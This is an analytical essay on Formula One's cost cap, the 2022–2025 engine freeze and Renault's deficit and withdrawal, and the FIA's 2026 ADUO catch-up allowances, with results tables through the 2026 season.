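McLaren caught up under the cap. It scored no points in the first two races of 2023 and was last in the constructors' championship. Lawrence reports in *FIA outline the pros and cons to F1's cost cap* that the team admitted its winter development had reached a dead end, and that it brought a heavily revised car to the Austrian Grand Prix in July. McLaren scored 17 points in the eight races before Austria and 285 in the fourteen from Austria onward, and finished fourth.

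Lawrence's second example from the same year is AlphaTauri, Red Bull's junior team, which adopted a design closer to Red Bull's own at the Singapore race in September and rose from last place to eighth. Williams instead made one set of upgrades early in the season and then concentrated on the 2024 car. Under the cap, a team can still afford one large change in a season if it gives up other things, but it can't afford many failed attempts, so McLaren's revised car had to work. Before 2021, Honda had recovered from several bad engines by paying for new ones, but a chassis team can no longer pay for repeated redesigns.

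In 2024 McLaren won its first constructors' title since 1998, with 666 points to Ferrari's 652. Red Bull won nine races to McLaren's six but finished third because Verstappen scored 437 of its 589 points and his teammate only 152. Two strong drivers, as well as a good car, therefore helped McLaren win the title. McLaren's lead was clearer in 2025, when it won 14 of the 24 races and scored 833 points, 364 more than Mercedes in second place.

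It is hard to say how much of this was due to the cap. McLaren had reorganised its aerodynamic department, and Rob Marshall, a senior designer, joined from Red Bull at the start of 2024, both of which could have happened without a cap. But McLaren had been spending much less than Mercedes, Ferrari and Red Bull before 2021, and without a cap those three could have responded to its new car by building several of their own. McLaren has also been a leading team for most of its history and finished third in 2020, the year before the cap began, so its rise is weak evidence about the prospects of a team like Haas.

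### How far the field closed up

The table below shows official results from two years before the cap to 2025. The "big four" are Mercedes, Ferrari, Red Bull and McLaren. Field spread is the gap in pace between the fastest and slowest teams as a share of lap time. A dash marks a season without a comparable figure.

| Season | Constructors' champion | Champion's wins | Share of wins | Teams that won a race | Big four's share of points | Field spread |
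|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Mercedes | 15 of 21 | 71% | 3 | 84% | – |
| 2020 | Mercedes | 13 of 17 | 76% | 4 | 71% | 3.0% |
| 2021 | Mercedes | 9 of 22 | 41% | 4 | 81% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | Red Bull | 17 of 22 | 77% | 3 | 85% | – |
| 2023 | Red Bull | 21 of 22 | 95% | 2 | 80% | – |
| 2024 | McLaren | 6 of 24 | 25% | 4 | 89% | – |
| 2025 | McLaren | 14 of 24 | 58% | 3 | 81% | About 1.4% |

The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from each team's pace in The Race's *The performance swings behind F1's golden year* (2021). In 2025 the whole field qualified within 1.14 seconds, about 1.4% of a typical lap. The two measures are not quite the same, but the difference between the earlier figures and the 2025 figure is too large to be explained by the change in method. In 2017 the slowest team was 3.64 seconds behind the fastest in qualifying, more than three times the gap in 2025.

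The gap between first and last is a poor measure of how the field changed in 2021, because Haas barely developed its car that year and fell further behind. Without Haas, the gap from Mercedes to the slowest remaining team, Williams, fell from 2.8% to 1.8% in one season. The average deficit across all ten teams fell from 1.66% to 1.25%.

The cars became much closer in pace and the champion changed twice, but the same four teams, Mercedes, Ferrari, Red Bull and McLaren, stayed at the front. They scored 84% of the points in 2019 and 81% in 2025. Their share was low in 2020 because Ferrari's results collapsed after the FIA's engine directives, not because of a cap. The four teams won 113 of the 114 races from 2021 to 2025. The exception was Alpine's win in Hungary in 2021, after a first-corner crash damaged or eliminated several faster cars. Other teams had won two of the 38 races in the two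 seasons before the cap.

Smaller gaps between the teams did not reliably make the championship close. Red Bull had its best season in the cap's third year, and McLaren won the 2025 title by a huge margin even though the field was closer than ever. The closer field mainly helps trailing teams in the fight for the lower places, where a small improvement can now move a team up several positions.

The teams' finances are the cap's clearest success, and a team at the back has to stay in business to have any chance of catching up. No team has closed since the cap began, whereas all three of the 2010 newcomers that raced had closed by early 2017. Szafnauer told Autosport that the cap had saved the teams from themselves, because they used to spend money they didn't have to go faster. Many teams now break even or make a profit, according to Asher, and the sale of a stake in 2025 valued McLaren at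 $4.1 billion.

### Other reasons for the change

Not everything that happened after 2021 was due to the cap. In its first season, the teams mostly raced their 2020 cars again because they had agreed during the pandemic to carry the designs over. The largest change at the front came from a rule about the floor. To limit the rise in cornering speeds and protect the tyres, the FIA made teams cut away part of the floor ahead of the rear wheels. This hurt Mercedes, whose car ran nearly level, more than Red Bull, whose car ran with its tail high. Toto Wolff of Mercedes believed the change was meant to slow his team. Autosport's *The inescapable conclusion from F1's slowing Red Bull debate in 2023* (2023) disputes this, since the teams had approved the change unanimously and first expected it to hurt cars like Red Bull's. Whatever the intent, Mercedes's share of wins fell from 76% to 41% for a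 reason that had little to do with money.

In 2022 the FIA introduced a new kind of car that gets much of its downforce from shaped tunnels under the floor. The change gave every team a fresh start and ended Mercedes's run of titles. Ferrari began the season with the strongest car, according to F1Technical's *How have the top teams evolved in recent seasons?*, but lost ground through poor strategy, unreliability and development that went wrong. The order among the leaders changed at once, as it had in 2009, when new aerodynamic rules arrived without a spending cap.

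After that the rules stayed much the same for four seasons. Hughes (2025), in *Why isn't 2025 F1 season as close as predicted?*, rejects as a myth the view, held by many in the sport, that cars converge under stable rules. He compares McLaren in 2025 with Red Bull in 2013, which won the last nine races of that year, in the fifth season of stable aerodynamic rules. Hughes is right that a leader can pull clear, since in both cases one team understood the rules better than the rest. But the field behind the leader can still bunch up, as it did in 2025. Early in 2026, when new rules and a new team arrived with a cap still in force, the spread roughly tripled. This is good evidence that stable rules had caused much of the narrowing, and that a cap alone does not keep cars close.

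Prize money also became more even in 2021, when a new Concorde Agreement reduced the special payments to leading teams and gave more to those lower down. This probably made the cap more effective, because a team that can afford only $100 million is still outspent by rivals at a $135 million limit. The old system was much harsher on small teams. RaceFans reports that finishing eleventh in 2016 left Manor $35 million short, and the team collapsed. Since 2021, prize money and new investors have allowed more teams to spend close to the cap. The field may therefore have closed up because smaller teams had more to spend, as well as because the cap limited the leaders.

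The handicap on aerodynamic testing, which began in the same season as the cap, also favoured the weaker teams by allowing them more testing. James Allison of Mercedes said in 2023 that it was "way too early" to judge whether the cap had brought the teams closer together, and that many more years would have to pass. After two more seasons the field was much closer, but the rules had also stayed stable and the teams at the back had continued to get extra testing.

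Engines had also become less of an obstacle for teams that bought them. In 2017 the slowest team, Sauber, was using Ferrari engines from the year before. McLaren's titles in 2024 and 2025 suggest that a customer's engine was by then little or no weaker than the works team's. The FIA also froze the engines again from 2022, so no maker could gain a large lead in power.

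## The engine freeze of 2022 to 2025 and Renault's deficit

Formula One's engine makers had planned to stop developing their engines for three seasons from 2023. They brought the freeze forward to 2022 because Honda was leaving. Red Bull wanted to keep using Honda's engines but had no engine department to develop them, so it would have fallen behind unless the other makers stopped too. On 11 February 2021 the FIA (2021) announced that all the teams and engine makers had voted for the earlier date.

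Red Bull's rivals also stood to gain from the freeze, because new engine rules were on the way. *F1's engine freeze* explains that without a freeze, existing makers would have had to divide their engineers between the current engine and the new one, while a newcomer could have worked only on the new one. The FIA was aiming to introduce the new engine in 2025, but it arrived in 2026, so the freeze lasted four seasons and a maker with a poor engine had to wait an extra year to replace it.

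### What the makers could still change

The FIA's *2022 Formula 1 Technical Regulations* (2021) gave engine makers until 1 March 2022 to finalize the combustion engine, turbocharger, MGU-H, exhaust, fuel and oil, and until 1 September to finalize the MGU-K, battery and control electronics. After those dates, the regulations allowed no upgrades until the end of 2025.

As with the V8s, makers could still ask the FIA to approve changes for reliability, safety or cost, with evidence of failures where appropriate. They could also make small changes to fit the engine into a new car, such as moving the turbocharger by up to 20 millimetres. According to The Race's *What manufacturers have attacked within F1 engine freeze*, makers could also update their engine software, using five versions in 2022 and one per season after that.

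The makers gained a good deal from these exceptions. Hywel Thomas, who ran Mercedes's engine company, said it found most of its gains in the first year of the freeze through software. Ferrari discovered a fundamental fault during 2022 and had to run its engines gently for the rest of the season, so fixing it would let Ferrari use power it already had. Bruno Famin, the head of Renault's engine factory at Viry-Châtillon, near Paris, said there were anywhere from 30 to 70 requests from the makers in 2022. He said in The Race's *Where performance gains can be made despite F1’s engine freeze* that the line between a repair and a power gain, already a problem with the V8s, is "not exactly always super clear".

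### How Renault fell behind

Renault had the weakest engine in 2021 and took a gamble by completely redesigning it before the deadline. The new engine separated the turbocharger's turbine from its compressor, as Mercedes had done since 2014. In *Renault pushing performance over reliability with new split-turbo F1 engine*, Laurent Rossi, chief executive of Alpine (Renault's renamed team), says he told his engineers to pursue power and accept breakdowns because the freeze would allow only reliability improvements. Famin said in The Race's *What Alpine gained – and risked – with its F1 engine gamble* that Renault had cut short its usual validation to keep developing until the last moment.

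At first this seemed to work. Famin estimated that the difference between the best and worst engines had shrunk to a third or a quarter of what it was in 2021, and Alpine finished fourth in the 2022 championship. Motor Sport's *Renault on the ropes* put all four engines within 10 horsepower of one another at the end of that season. If both are right, the gap in 2021 was 30 to 40 horsepower. But by the summer of 2023, Motor Sport put Renault about 25 horsepower behind the other three. Much of the old gap had returned while the engines were supposedly frozen.

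Renault's plan depended on failures in parts whose repair could also add power. *F1 rejected Alpine's bid for engine power boost* (2023), which relays reporting by Auto Motor und Sport, reports that most of the failures were in the water pump, where a repair could not add power. Ferrari's winter repairs were to its combustion engine and electric motors. The same article suggests that Renault had been more cautious than its rivals about trading reliability for power, but Rossi and Famin had both described the opposite policy. Renault did give up a little power for a more compact engine, which may be part of the explanation. Motor Sport also attributes some of the rivals' gains to better fuel and oil, which is puzzling because the FIA had frozen both in March 2022.

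### The agreement to correct a gap

The FIA compared the engines during the first half of 2023 and found one "notable performance gap", according to its *Formula 1 Commission Meeting 28.07.23* (2023). The FIA added that the engine makers had agreed, at the start of the rules cycle, that adjustments would be possible from 2023 so that no maker would be locked into a large deficit. The makers at the meeting asked an advisory committee to propose a remedy.

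The FIA did not name the underpowered manufacturer or publish the size of its power deficit. Autosport's *Alpine abandons F1 engine equalisation push* reports that Renault's engine produced 15 to 25 kilowatts (20 to 33 horsepower) less than the other three manufacturers' engines, which were closely matched. Auto Motor und Sport gave a lower figure of 15 to 20 horsepower, which it said the FIA had calculated from torque sensor data.

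The makers had never put the agreement in the technical rules, whose appendix on the freeze has no clause on correcting a gap. People in the sport gave different accounts of how large a gap had to be for the agreement to apply. Otmar Szafnauer, Alpine's team principal until that July, said in Autosport's *Red Bull backs F1 engine equalisation move* that a deficit of 1% was supposed to lead to talks in good faith. According to Foster's *Alpine censure rival PU manufacturers for breaking ‘gentlemen’s agreement’*, Alpine based its own case on 2%. Toto Wolff of Mercedes spoke of 3%, the figure the makers had chosen for the 2026 rules, and said in Autosport's *Wolff: Ferrari and Mercedes do not see claimed Alpine F1 power deficit* that Mercedes saw "nothing close" to it in its own measurements.

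Including the electric motor, these engines produced roughly 1,000 horsepower, so the choice of threshold largely settled the matter:

| Threshold | Cited by | Horsepower | If Renault was 15–20 hp behind | If Renault was 20–33 hp behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Szafnauer | 10 | Over | Over |
| 2% | Alpine | 20 | At or under | At or over |
| 3% | Wolff | 30 | Under | Over only at the top of the range |

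Alpine also weakened its own case. On the day of the FIA's announcement, Famin, the new interim team principal, was asked how Alpine could win with an engine so short of power. The FIA's *F1 - 2023 Belgian Grand Prix - Friday Press Conference Transcript* (2023) records his reply that the engine was down on power, but "I don't think it's so down".

### How the correction failed

Renault proposed that it be allowed more fuel. Each kilogram an hour above the limit would have added about 8 horsepower, so about three would have made up its 25-horsepower deficit. Rivals disliked the idea because engineers could have made the change quickly and without redesigning anything. Freeman, in *The engine idea Mercedes warns would be a ‘catastrophe’ for F1*, reports that Wolff called the proposal a "bankruptcy declaration" for the sport. Fred Vasseur, Ferrari's team principal, said it would be the start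 of balance of performance, the system in sports-car racing in which officials add weight or cut power to keep different cars level. Freeman adds that manufacturers at the Le Mans 24 Hours have deliberately run below their true pace to win a more favourable adjustment.

Wolff was willing to discuss more test-bench time or extra upgrades once everyone agreed on the size of the deficit. Vasseur accepted that the engine makers had intended to help anyone "completely out of the range", according to RacingNews365's *Ferrari warning over F1 engine performance balance*, but he doubted that Renault was. He also worried that a maker allowed to develop alone might end up ahead of the others, which would then need new upgrades to catch up.

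By November Alpine had proposed a set of upgrades, failed to get full support from its rivals and withdrawn them. The FIA then closed its assessment. Famin told Autosport that the gain was too small to justify distracting engineers from the 2026 engine. Szafnauer, who had left by then, accused the other makers of breaking their promise. Harden's *Broken ‘gentleman’s agreement’ leaves Renault with an ‘impossible’ task* quotes him as saying that a gentleman's agreement in Formula One is "sometimes worth having and other times not". He admitted that he had not been there when the makers reached this one.

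### Whether rivals should have a veto

The rivals had a reasonable case against helping Renault. The makers had over a year between the vote and the first deadline, and Renault used it to design a new engine. If it had chosen badly, giving it free power would have rewarded the mistake and devalued the others' work. Wolff said that Formula One could not make up regulations "on the fly" because somebody was not performing. A maker that expected help later might also do less work before a deadline.

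But this case is weaker if the engines were within 10 horsepower of each other at the end of 2022. Most of Renault's deficit would then have appeared after the main deadline, through exceptions to the freeze. Renault had the same right to use those exceptions, but a maker's gain from them depended partly on which of its parts had failed. As in the V8 years, Renault was not free to build a better engine.

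The makers' positions tended to follow their interests. Before the 2021 vote, Ferrari and Red Bull wanted a mechanism, possibly extra fuel flow, to help any maker that began 2022 far behind, while Mercedes and Renault opposed it, according to The Race's *Early F1 engine development freeze agreed for 2022*. Ferrari had just raced the weakest engine of 2020. Two years later, its engine was among the best, and it opposed Renault's request for the kind of help Renault had previously resisted. Red Bull was more consistent. Christian Horner had wanted equalisation when Red Bull used Renault engines, and in 2023 he favoured talks, provided the FIA showed everyone the data.

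A promise to negotiate later did little for Renault, because by the time the manufacturers negotiated, the others knew who would benefit. To be useful, the promise would have needed an agreement in 2021, when any of them might still have needed help, on how to measure a power deficit, how large it had to be to trigger help, and what that help would be. The 2026 rules set out a catch-up procedure in advance.

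### Why Renault stopped making engines

On 30 September 2024 Renault, a former champion, confirmed that it would stop making Formula One engines after 2025. Autosport's *Renault to end F1 engine project with Alpine set for Mercedes switch in 2026* describes staff protests against the decision. Alpine, Renault's team, later signed a contract to use Mercedes engines and gearboxes until at least 2030, according to RNZ's *Renault's Alpine F1 team to use Mercedes engines from 2026* (2024). Mercedes had previously refused to help Renault.

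Renault's chief executive, Luca de Meo, mostly cited money, not the freeze, when explaining why Renault would stop making Formula One engines. Making them cost 200 to 250 million euros a year, and buying them would cost less than $20 million, according to SuperSport's *De Meo says Renault will not sell Alpine F1 'family jewel'* (2024). Even the lower estimate for making engines is about eleven times the price of buying them. He also said, in *What we learned about Renault's F1 engine shutdown*, that Renault's engine factory at Viry had 340 people working on Formula One, compared with 900 at Mercedes, and lacked the facilities to lead in batteries and energy recovery, which would matter more in 2026. Renault had wanted to leave the sport when he arrived four years earlier, before the freeze began.

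The FIA's supply rules made it easier for Renault to stop making engines. From 2022 an engine maker could charge a customer no more than 15 million euros for a season's basic supply, and had to give every customer the same hardware, software and ways of running the engine as its own team. Valantine reports in *The truth behind Renault’s power unit closure after Mercedes switch* that Flavio Briatore, Alpine's adviser, told Auto Motor und Sport that Renault's engine "only costs us money but brings us nothing", and pointed to McLaren's success with Mercedes engines. The rules help teams without engine factories to compete, but they also give a maker of weak engines a good reason to close its factory.

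The freeze would not have held Renault back in 2026, because every maker had to start with a new design that year. Renault's engine staff said their 2026 engine was on target. In its answer to a parliamentary question recorded in Giletti's *Production française des moteurs de Formule 1*, the French government linked the closure to the cost of the 2026 rules and Renault's investment in electric cars, and did not mention the freeze.

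The freeze may still have contributed through Alpine's results. De Meo complained that poor results were costing the team bonuses and sponsors, and that another two such years would finish the project. Freeman reports estimates that a 30-horsepower deficit slowed Alpine by up to three tenths of a second a lap, while Motor Sport's sources put the loss at half a second including energy recovery. This probably made little difference to Alpine's championship position in 2023, when it finished sixth, 160 points behind fifth place and 92 ahead of seventh. But the same deficit loses a team more places as the field closes up. By 2025 three tenths was about a quarter of the qualifying gap between first and last, and Alpine finished last.

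### Competition among the other three makers

For Ferrari, Honda and Mercedes, the freeze did much of what its supporters had hoped. Their engines were close in power, and the teams using them had to look elsewhere for an advantage. Official results give these race wins by make of engine:

| Season | Honda | Mercedes | Ferrari | Renault | Constructors' champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Red Bull (Honda) |
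| 2023 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Red Bull (Honda) |
| 2024 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0 | McLaren (Mercedes) |
| 2025 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | McLaren (Mercedes) |

Cars with Mercedes engines won no races in 2023 and 16 in 2025, although the engine hardware had no performance upgrade in that time. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from the rest of the car and the drivers. McLaren, which buys its engines from Mercedes, took 20 of the 26 wins by Mercedes-powered cars in 2024 and 2025. Red Bull's 21 wins in 2023 are equally hard to attribute to its engine, because AlphaTauri used the same one and finished eighth in the championship.

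Even Renault's deficit mattered less than differences in the rest of the car. In 2023 the four teams with Mercedes engines finished second, fourth, fifth and seventh. Alpine, with the weakest engine in the field, finished ahead of Williams, AlphaTauri, Alfa Romeo and Haas.

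## The 2026 season: new engines, catch-up allowances and new entrants

Renault stopped making Formula One engines just as the sport switched to new engines and new cars for 2026. The FIA also raised the spending caps and added catch-up allowances for engine makers, the kind of help Renault had sought from its rivals in 2023 but didn't get. Audi and Red Bull raced their own engines for the first time, Honda returned with a new partner, and Cadillac became the eleventh team. Mercedes won both titles. All the teams had designed their new cars under a spending cap, so the season is a fairly good test of what advantage an established team keeps when it can't outspend the others.

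### New engines and cars

The combustion engine is still a turbocharged 1.6-litre V6, but it now produces about 400 kilowatts (540 horsepower), down from 630 (850). The electric motor can add up to 350 kilowatts, up from 120. Electricity therefore supplies about 47% of peak power, up from 16%. The FIA also dropped the MGU-H, a generator on the turbocharger that established manufacturers had spent years developing and a newcomer would have struggled to match.

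The electric motor supplies a smaller share of the car's energy than of its peak power because the battery soon runs down. At the start of the season, a car could recover up to 8 megajoules a lap in qualifying, enough to run the motor at full power for about 23 seconds of a lap that typically takes 80 or 90. Drivers spend part of the lap recharging, sometimes by running the motor against the engine at full throttle, which slows the car on the straights. In Japan, Oliver Bearman of Haas crashed heavily after closing fast on a car that was recharging. From the Miami race in May, the FIA cut the qualifying limit to 7 megajoules and let cars recharge at a higher rate to reduce the time spent recharging.

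The cars also became 10 centimetres narrower and 30 kilograms lighter, with a wheelbase 20 centimetres shorter. Both wings now move to reduce drag on the straights, and the floor relies less on the shaped tunnels that had produced much of the downforce since 2022. Some of what teams had learned about the old floors over four seasons was no longer useful.

### How much the caps really rose

The headline cap for teams rose 59%, from $135 million to $215 million, mostly because the FIA now counts costs it used to exclude. For a 24-race season, the old cap came to $140.4 million before inflation. Consumer prices in the G7 countries rose by roughly 15 to 20% between 2021 and 2025. If the FIA's index rose by the same amount, teams could already spend about $161 million to $168 million in 2025. That leaves $47 million to $54 million of the increase, which mainly reflects the newly counted costs.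 Teams probably gained little real spending power, though these figures can't rule out a small increase.

The separate cap for engine makers rose from $95 million a year to $130 million. The cap had applied since 2023, so it covered most of the work on the 2026 engines. During those years, the FIA let new makers spend somewhat more than established ones and gave them extra time on test benches, because they had to build facilities and knowledge that the others already had.

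### How ADUO works

Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities (ADUO) is the FIA's scheme for letting makers that are behind change their frozen combustion engines. During each of several periods in the season, the FIA measures the power of every maker's combustion engine and uses the best as the benchmark. Each maker's shortfall is

deficit = (best engine's power − maker's power) ÷ best engine's power

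If the best engine produces 400 kilowatts and another produces 390, the second has a deficit of 2.5%. Walsh (2026), in *FIA announce ADUO ruling as Mercedes and Ferrari handed boosts*, lists what each deficit earns. The horsepower column assumes that the best engine produces 540:

| Deficit | Horsepower | Upgrades for 2026 | Upgrades for 2027 | Extra spending | Extra test-bench hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
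| Under 2% | Under 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–4% | 11–22 | 1 | 1 | $3 million | 70 |
| 4–6% | 22–32 | 2 | 2 | $4.65 million | 100 |
| 6–8% | 32–43 | 2 | 2 | $6.35 million | 150 |
| 8–10% | 43–54 | 2 | 2 | $8 million | 190 |

The extra money is a small help, since $3 million is about 2% of the engine makers' cap and $8 million about 6%.

Renault would probably have qualified for help under these rules. Autosport estimated its 2023 deficit at 15 to 25 kilowatts, or about 2.4 to 4% of the 630 kilowatts that a combustion engine then produced. The lower estimate of 15 to 20 horsepower would have put the deficit close to the 2% threshold. The FIA would have decided the matter by measurement, and Renault's rivals would have had no vote.

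The engine makers knew the first ruling by June, and on 26 August the FIA published the results of its first two reviews. Red Bull Ford had the best combustion engine in its first season as a maker. Mercedes was more than 2% behind, so it was allowed one upgrade for 2026 and another for 2027. Ferrari, Honda and Audi were each more than 4% behind and were allowed two for each year. The FIA did not publish the exact deficits or explain in detail how it had measured them.

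The FIA awarded no more upgrades in its third review, published in November. Hunt (2026) infers in *Flawed Formula* that every maker stayed in the same band. But the FIA said only that the gaps had "evolved" and that no maker had qualified for a further upgrade, which would also be true if some makers had caught up.

### Whether a maker can gain by hiding power

Mercedes had won the first six races of the season, while Red Bull had managed two third places. The ranking therefore gave Mercedes help to catch a team it was beating easily. In July, after the Belgian Grand Prix, Toto Wolff of Mercedes said that "we have the most powerful power unit". According to Hunt, the remark interested senior people at Red Bull.

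Both Wolff and the FIA could be right, because Wolff was talking about the whole power unit and the FIA measured only the combustion engine. If an engine is 10 kilowatts short and the driver is at full throttle for 60 seconds of a lap, the car loses 0.6 megajoules. The maker could offset this by recovering and delivering that much more electricity, which is less than a tenth of the 8 megajoules a car could recover in qualifying. A maker with an excellent electrical system and a merely good engine can therefore lead on the track and still qualify for an upgrade.

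In January 2025 Adrian Newey warned that one maker might build a dominant combustion engine and keep its lead for the whole life of the rules, because they made it hard for others to catch up. He thought electrical systems would be easier to match. Hunt suggests that this warning may have influenced the FIA's decision to single out the combustion engine, although the only evidence is that the allowance rules came later. The decision left makers free to gain on the electrical side without losing their allowance.

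*Audi questions Mercedes ADUO advantage* (2026) reports that Mattia Binotto, who runs Audi's team, called the Mercedes engine "in no way inferior" to Red Bull's. He said Mercedes might not have used the engine's full potential, either for reliability or because it had "cleverly managed to secure this ADUO advantage". He gave no measurements, and the article includes no reply from Mercedes. As a rival, Binotto had an interest in the matter, and he was in charge of Ferrari when other teams suspected its engine of breaking the fuel-flow limit.

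The incentive he described is real, and strongest for a team that is winning comfortably. Hiding 2% of the engine's power would mean giving up about 11 horsepower, or one to two tenths of a second a lap by the estimates people in the sport used for earlier engines. That would drop a midfield team several places, but a team winning every race might lose nothing and would gain an upgrade in each of two seasons. Because the allowances are set in bands, a maker with a deficit of 4.1% also gets two upgrades for the season while a maker with 3.9% gets one, although the difference between them is only about one horsepower.

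The FIA had foreseen the problem. The Race's *How far F1 will go to keep its 2026 field close* describes a clause that lets the FIA withdraw upgrades if an engine's performance after the measuring period is out of line with its performance before. The FIA can also step in if the help gives a maker an unfair advantage over those that received none. These powers should catch a maker that runs at low power for a few races and then turns the engine up. They would be less useful against one that holds back a little power all year or has a genuine reason to be careful. Mercedes did have reliability trouble in 2026, although Formula 1's *Mercedes braced for a ‘more intense’ second half to 2026* (2026) mentions battery and electrical faults, not weak combustion engines.

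Nothing published shows that Mercedes hid any power. The threshold for catch-up allowances may have mattered more than any attempt to hide power. In 2025 the rules still set it at 3%, and the FIA later lowered it to 2%. Mercedes was somewhere between 2% and 4% behind, so it might have received no allowance under the old threshold.

### Plans for 2027, and the MotoGP alternative

Nikolas Tombazis of the FIA said in November that the FIA was working with the makers and teams on "refinements to the methodology", but it had not yet announced any. Hunt lists two possible changes. The FIA could take turbocharger pressure and operating temperatures into account when it measures the combustion engine, or it could measure the whole hybrid system. Measuring the whole system would deal with the oddest feature of the 2026 rankings, but it would be harder, because the power a car gets from its battery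 depends on the circuit and on how the team uses it. The planned 5% increase in fuel flow will also make the combustion engine a little more important in 2027.

Binotto wanted the FIA to hand out upgrades according to a ranking, as it does with wind-tunnel time. MotoGP, the leading motorcycle championship, already bases its allowances on results, sorting manufacturers into four ranks by the share of the available points they have won. A manufacturer with at least 85% gets the fewest test tyres and may not enter extra riders as wild cards. One with less than 35% may develop its engine during the season and test with its regular riders.

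A rough calculation shows how different this would be from ADUO. A Formula One team that finished first and second in every race and sprint of 2026 would have scored 1,079 points. Mercedes scored 68% of that, Ferrari 51%, Red Bull 45%, Audi 3% and Aston Martin, the only team with Honda engines, less than 1%. On MotoGP's scale Mercedes would be in the second rank, Ferrari and Red Bull in the third, and Audi and Honda in the last. Red Bull would get more help than Mercedes, where ADUO gave it less. (MotoGP counts only a maker's best motorcycle in each race, so the comparison is loose.)

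Race results are much harder to fake than engine power, since a maker has to lose races to look weak. They suit MotoGP as a basis for allowances because each maker there builds the whole motorcycle. In Formula One, they would be a poor guide to the engine. Williams scored 16 points in 2026 with the same make of engine that Mercedes used to win the title. A maker whose only team had built a bad car could also be allowed engine upgrades it didn't need.

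### How the season went

Kimi Antonelli of Mercedes became Formula One's youngest champion, winning the drivers' title with four races to spare. He finished with 442 points to Max Verstappen's 341, according to F1VILÁG's *Íme a 2026-os Forma-1-es világbajnokság végeredménye!* (2026). Mercedes secured its ninth constructors' title in São Paulo, a week after Antonelli won his, as Formula 1's *Rivals congratulate Mercedes on Constructors' Championship* (2026) reports.

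Third place in the constructors' championship changed hands after the last race. El Destape's *Así quedó la Copa de Constructores de la Fórmula 1* (2026) listed McLaren one point ahead of Red Bull at the finish in Abu Dhabi. The stewards then gave Lando Norris a five-second penalty for leaving the track and gaining an advantage, which took two points from McLaren and gave Mercedes two, according to Beyond the Flag's *Formula 1 changes the standings, immediately after the 2026 season ends* (2026). Red Bull so finished third by one point. The FIA allots testing by championship position, so McLaren, in fourth, will get 16 more wind-tunnel runs than Red Bull in each testing period of early 2027.

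The table below gives the final totals and divides them using the standings after 17 races in Hardy (2026), in *Quand Mercedes va-t-elle conquérir le titre constructeurs 2026 ?*:

| Team | Engine | Place in 2025 | First 17 races | Last 6 races | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | Mercedes | 2 | 578 | 158 | 736 |
| Ferrari | Ferrari | 4 | 444 | 101 | 545 |
| Red Bull | Red Bull Ford | 3 | 332 | 153 | 485 |
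| McLaren | Mercedes | 1 | 339 | 145 | 484 |
| Racing Bulls | Red Bull Ford | 6 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| Alpine | Mercedes | 10 | 68 | 21 | 89 |
| Haas | Ferrari | 8 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Audi | Audi | 9 (as Sauber) | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Williams | Mercedes | 5 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Aston Martin | Honda | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Cadillac | Ferrari | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mercedes built its lead early, winning the first six races. It won two of the next five and three of the four after that. Verstappen then won five of the last eight for Red Bull, leaving Mercedes with at most three. Mercedes still scored the most points over the last six races, but only five more than Red Bull and 13 more than McLaren.

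Mercedes's own reliability problems explain part of the change in the summer. Formula 1 estimates that the team lost more than 60 points to them in the first eleven races, after which it led Ferrari by 72. Without them, the lead might have been nearly twice as large. Mercedes still finished the season 191 points ahead of the second-placed team, partly because different rivals beat it at different races.

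The results don't support crediting ADUO with closing the gap. Red Bull, the only maker that received no upgrade, improved the most, from 17% of all points in the first 17 races to 25% in the last six. Ferrari was entitled to two upgrades, but its share fell from 23% to 17%. McLaren's share rose from 18% to 24% with Mercedes engines, so any upgrade that helped McLaren was also available to the leader. Most of the catching up must have come from the cars, or from teams learning to manage the new engines.

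Mercedes, Ferrari, Red Bull and McLaren remained the top four teams, winning all 23 races and scoring 89% of the points, up from 81% in 2025. Their order changed, though. Ferrari rose from fourth to second, McLaren fell from first to fourth, and only Red Bull kept its place. Formula 1's *What the teams said* (2026) quotes Laurent Mekies, who runs Red Bull, as expecting four top teams "to be fighting very closely" in 2027.

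### How the newcomers did

The four entrants began with very different resources, and "newcomer" is a loose description of most of them.

Red Bull founded its engine company in 2021, when Honda was about to leave. It built a factory beside its racing team in Milton Keynes and hired people who had made Formula One engines elsewhere, including some from Mercedes. Ford joined in 2023 to help, mainly with the electrical side. Red Bull had about five years to prepare and a leading team to design for. Its first engine was the best in the field by the FIA's measure. This is the strongest case in the sport's recent history of a new maker matching the established ones, and it happened after a reset, when everyone had to design a new engine. Honda, by contrast, joined in 2015, a year after the others had raced their first hybrids, and needed seven seasons to catch up.

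Audi bought the Sauber team, which had a factory and wind tunnel in Switzerland, and developed its engine in Germany. It knew hybrid racing from Le Mans but had never made a Formula One engine. Its first one was more than 4% short of Red Bull's, and the team finished eighth, one place higher than Sauber had in 2025. Audi used its first ADUO upgrade quickly, fitting a revised turbocharger at Barcelona in June to make the car easier to drive. Allan McNish, its racing director, then said the next real step would probably not come until 2027. Audi had permission for another upgrade in 2026 but apparently had no large improvement ready. Ferrari and Renault were in the same position at the start of 2015, when they had tokens left over.

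Honda is the hardest case to explain. Engines made by Honda won 38 of the 44 races in 2022 and 2023, and the company supplied Red Bull until the end of 2025. But it had officially left the sport after 2021 and reassigned engineers to other work before it committed to the 2026 rules. Its new partner, Aston Martin, had a new factory and wind tunnel and had hired Newey. In 2026 Aston Martin and Honda scored seven points, none of them in the last six races, and the team dropped from seventh to tenth. Shintaro Orihara, Honda's chief race engineer, said in June that Honda would follow a long-term plan instead of making small updates. Mike Krack of Aston Martin put the team at "80 or 90 percent" of its rivals' performance. If he meant that literally, the gap would be very large, since the whole field had qualified within 1.4% in 2025.

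A company's history was therefore a poor guide to how good its engine would be. Red Bull had never made an engine before, yet its engine came first, while Honda came in the bottom group despite having made championship-winning engines. Red Bull did have a group of experienced people who had worked on this one engine without interruption. Formula One know-how seems to belong more to groups of engineers who work together than to companies. A rich newcomer can hire these engineers, though it took Red Bull years.

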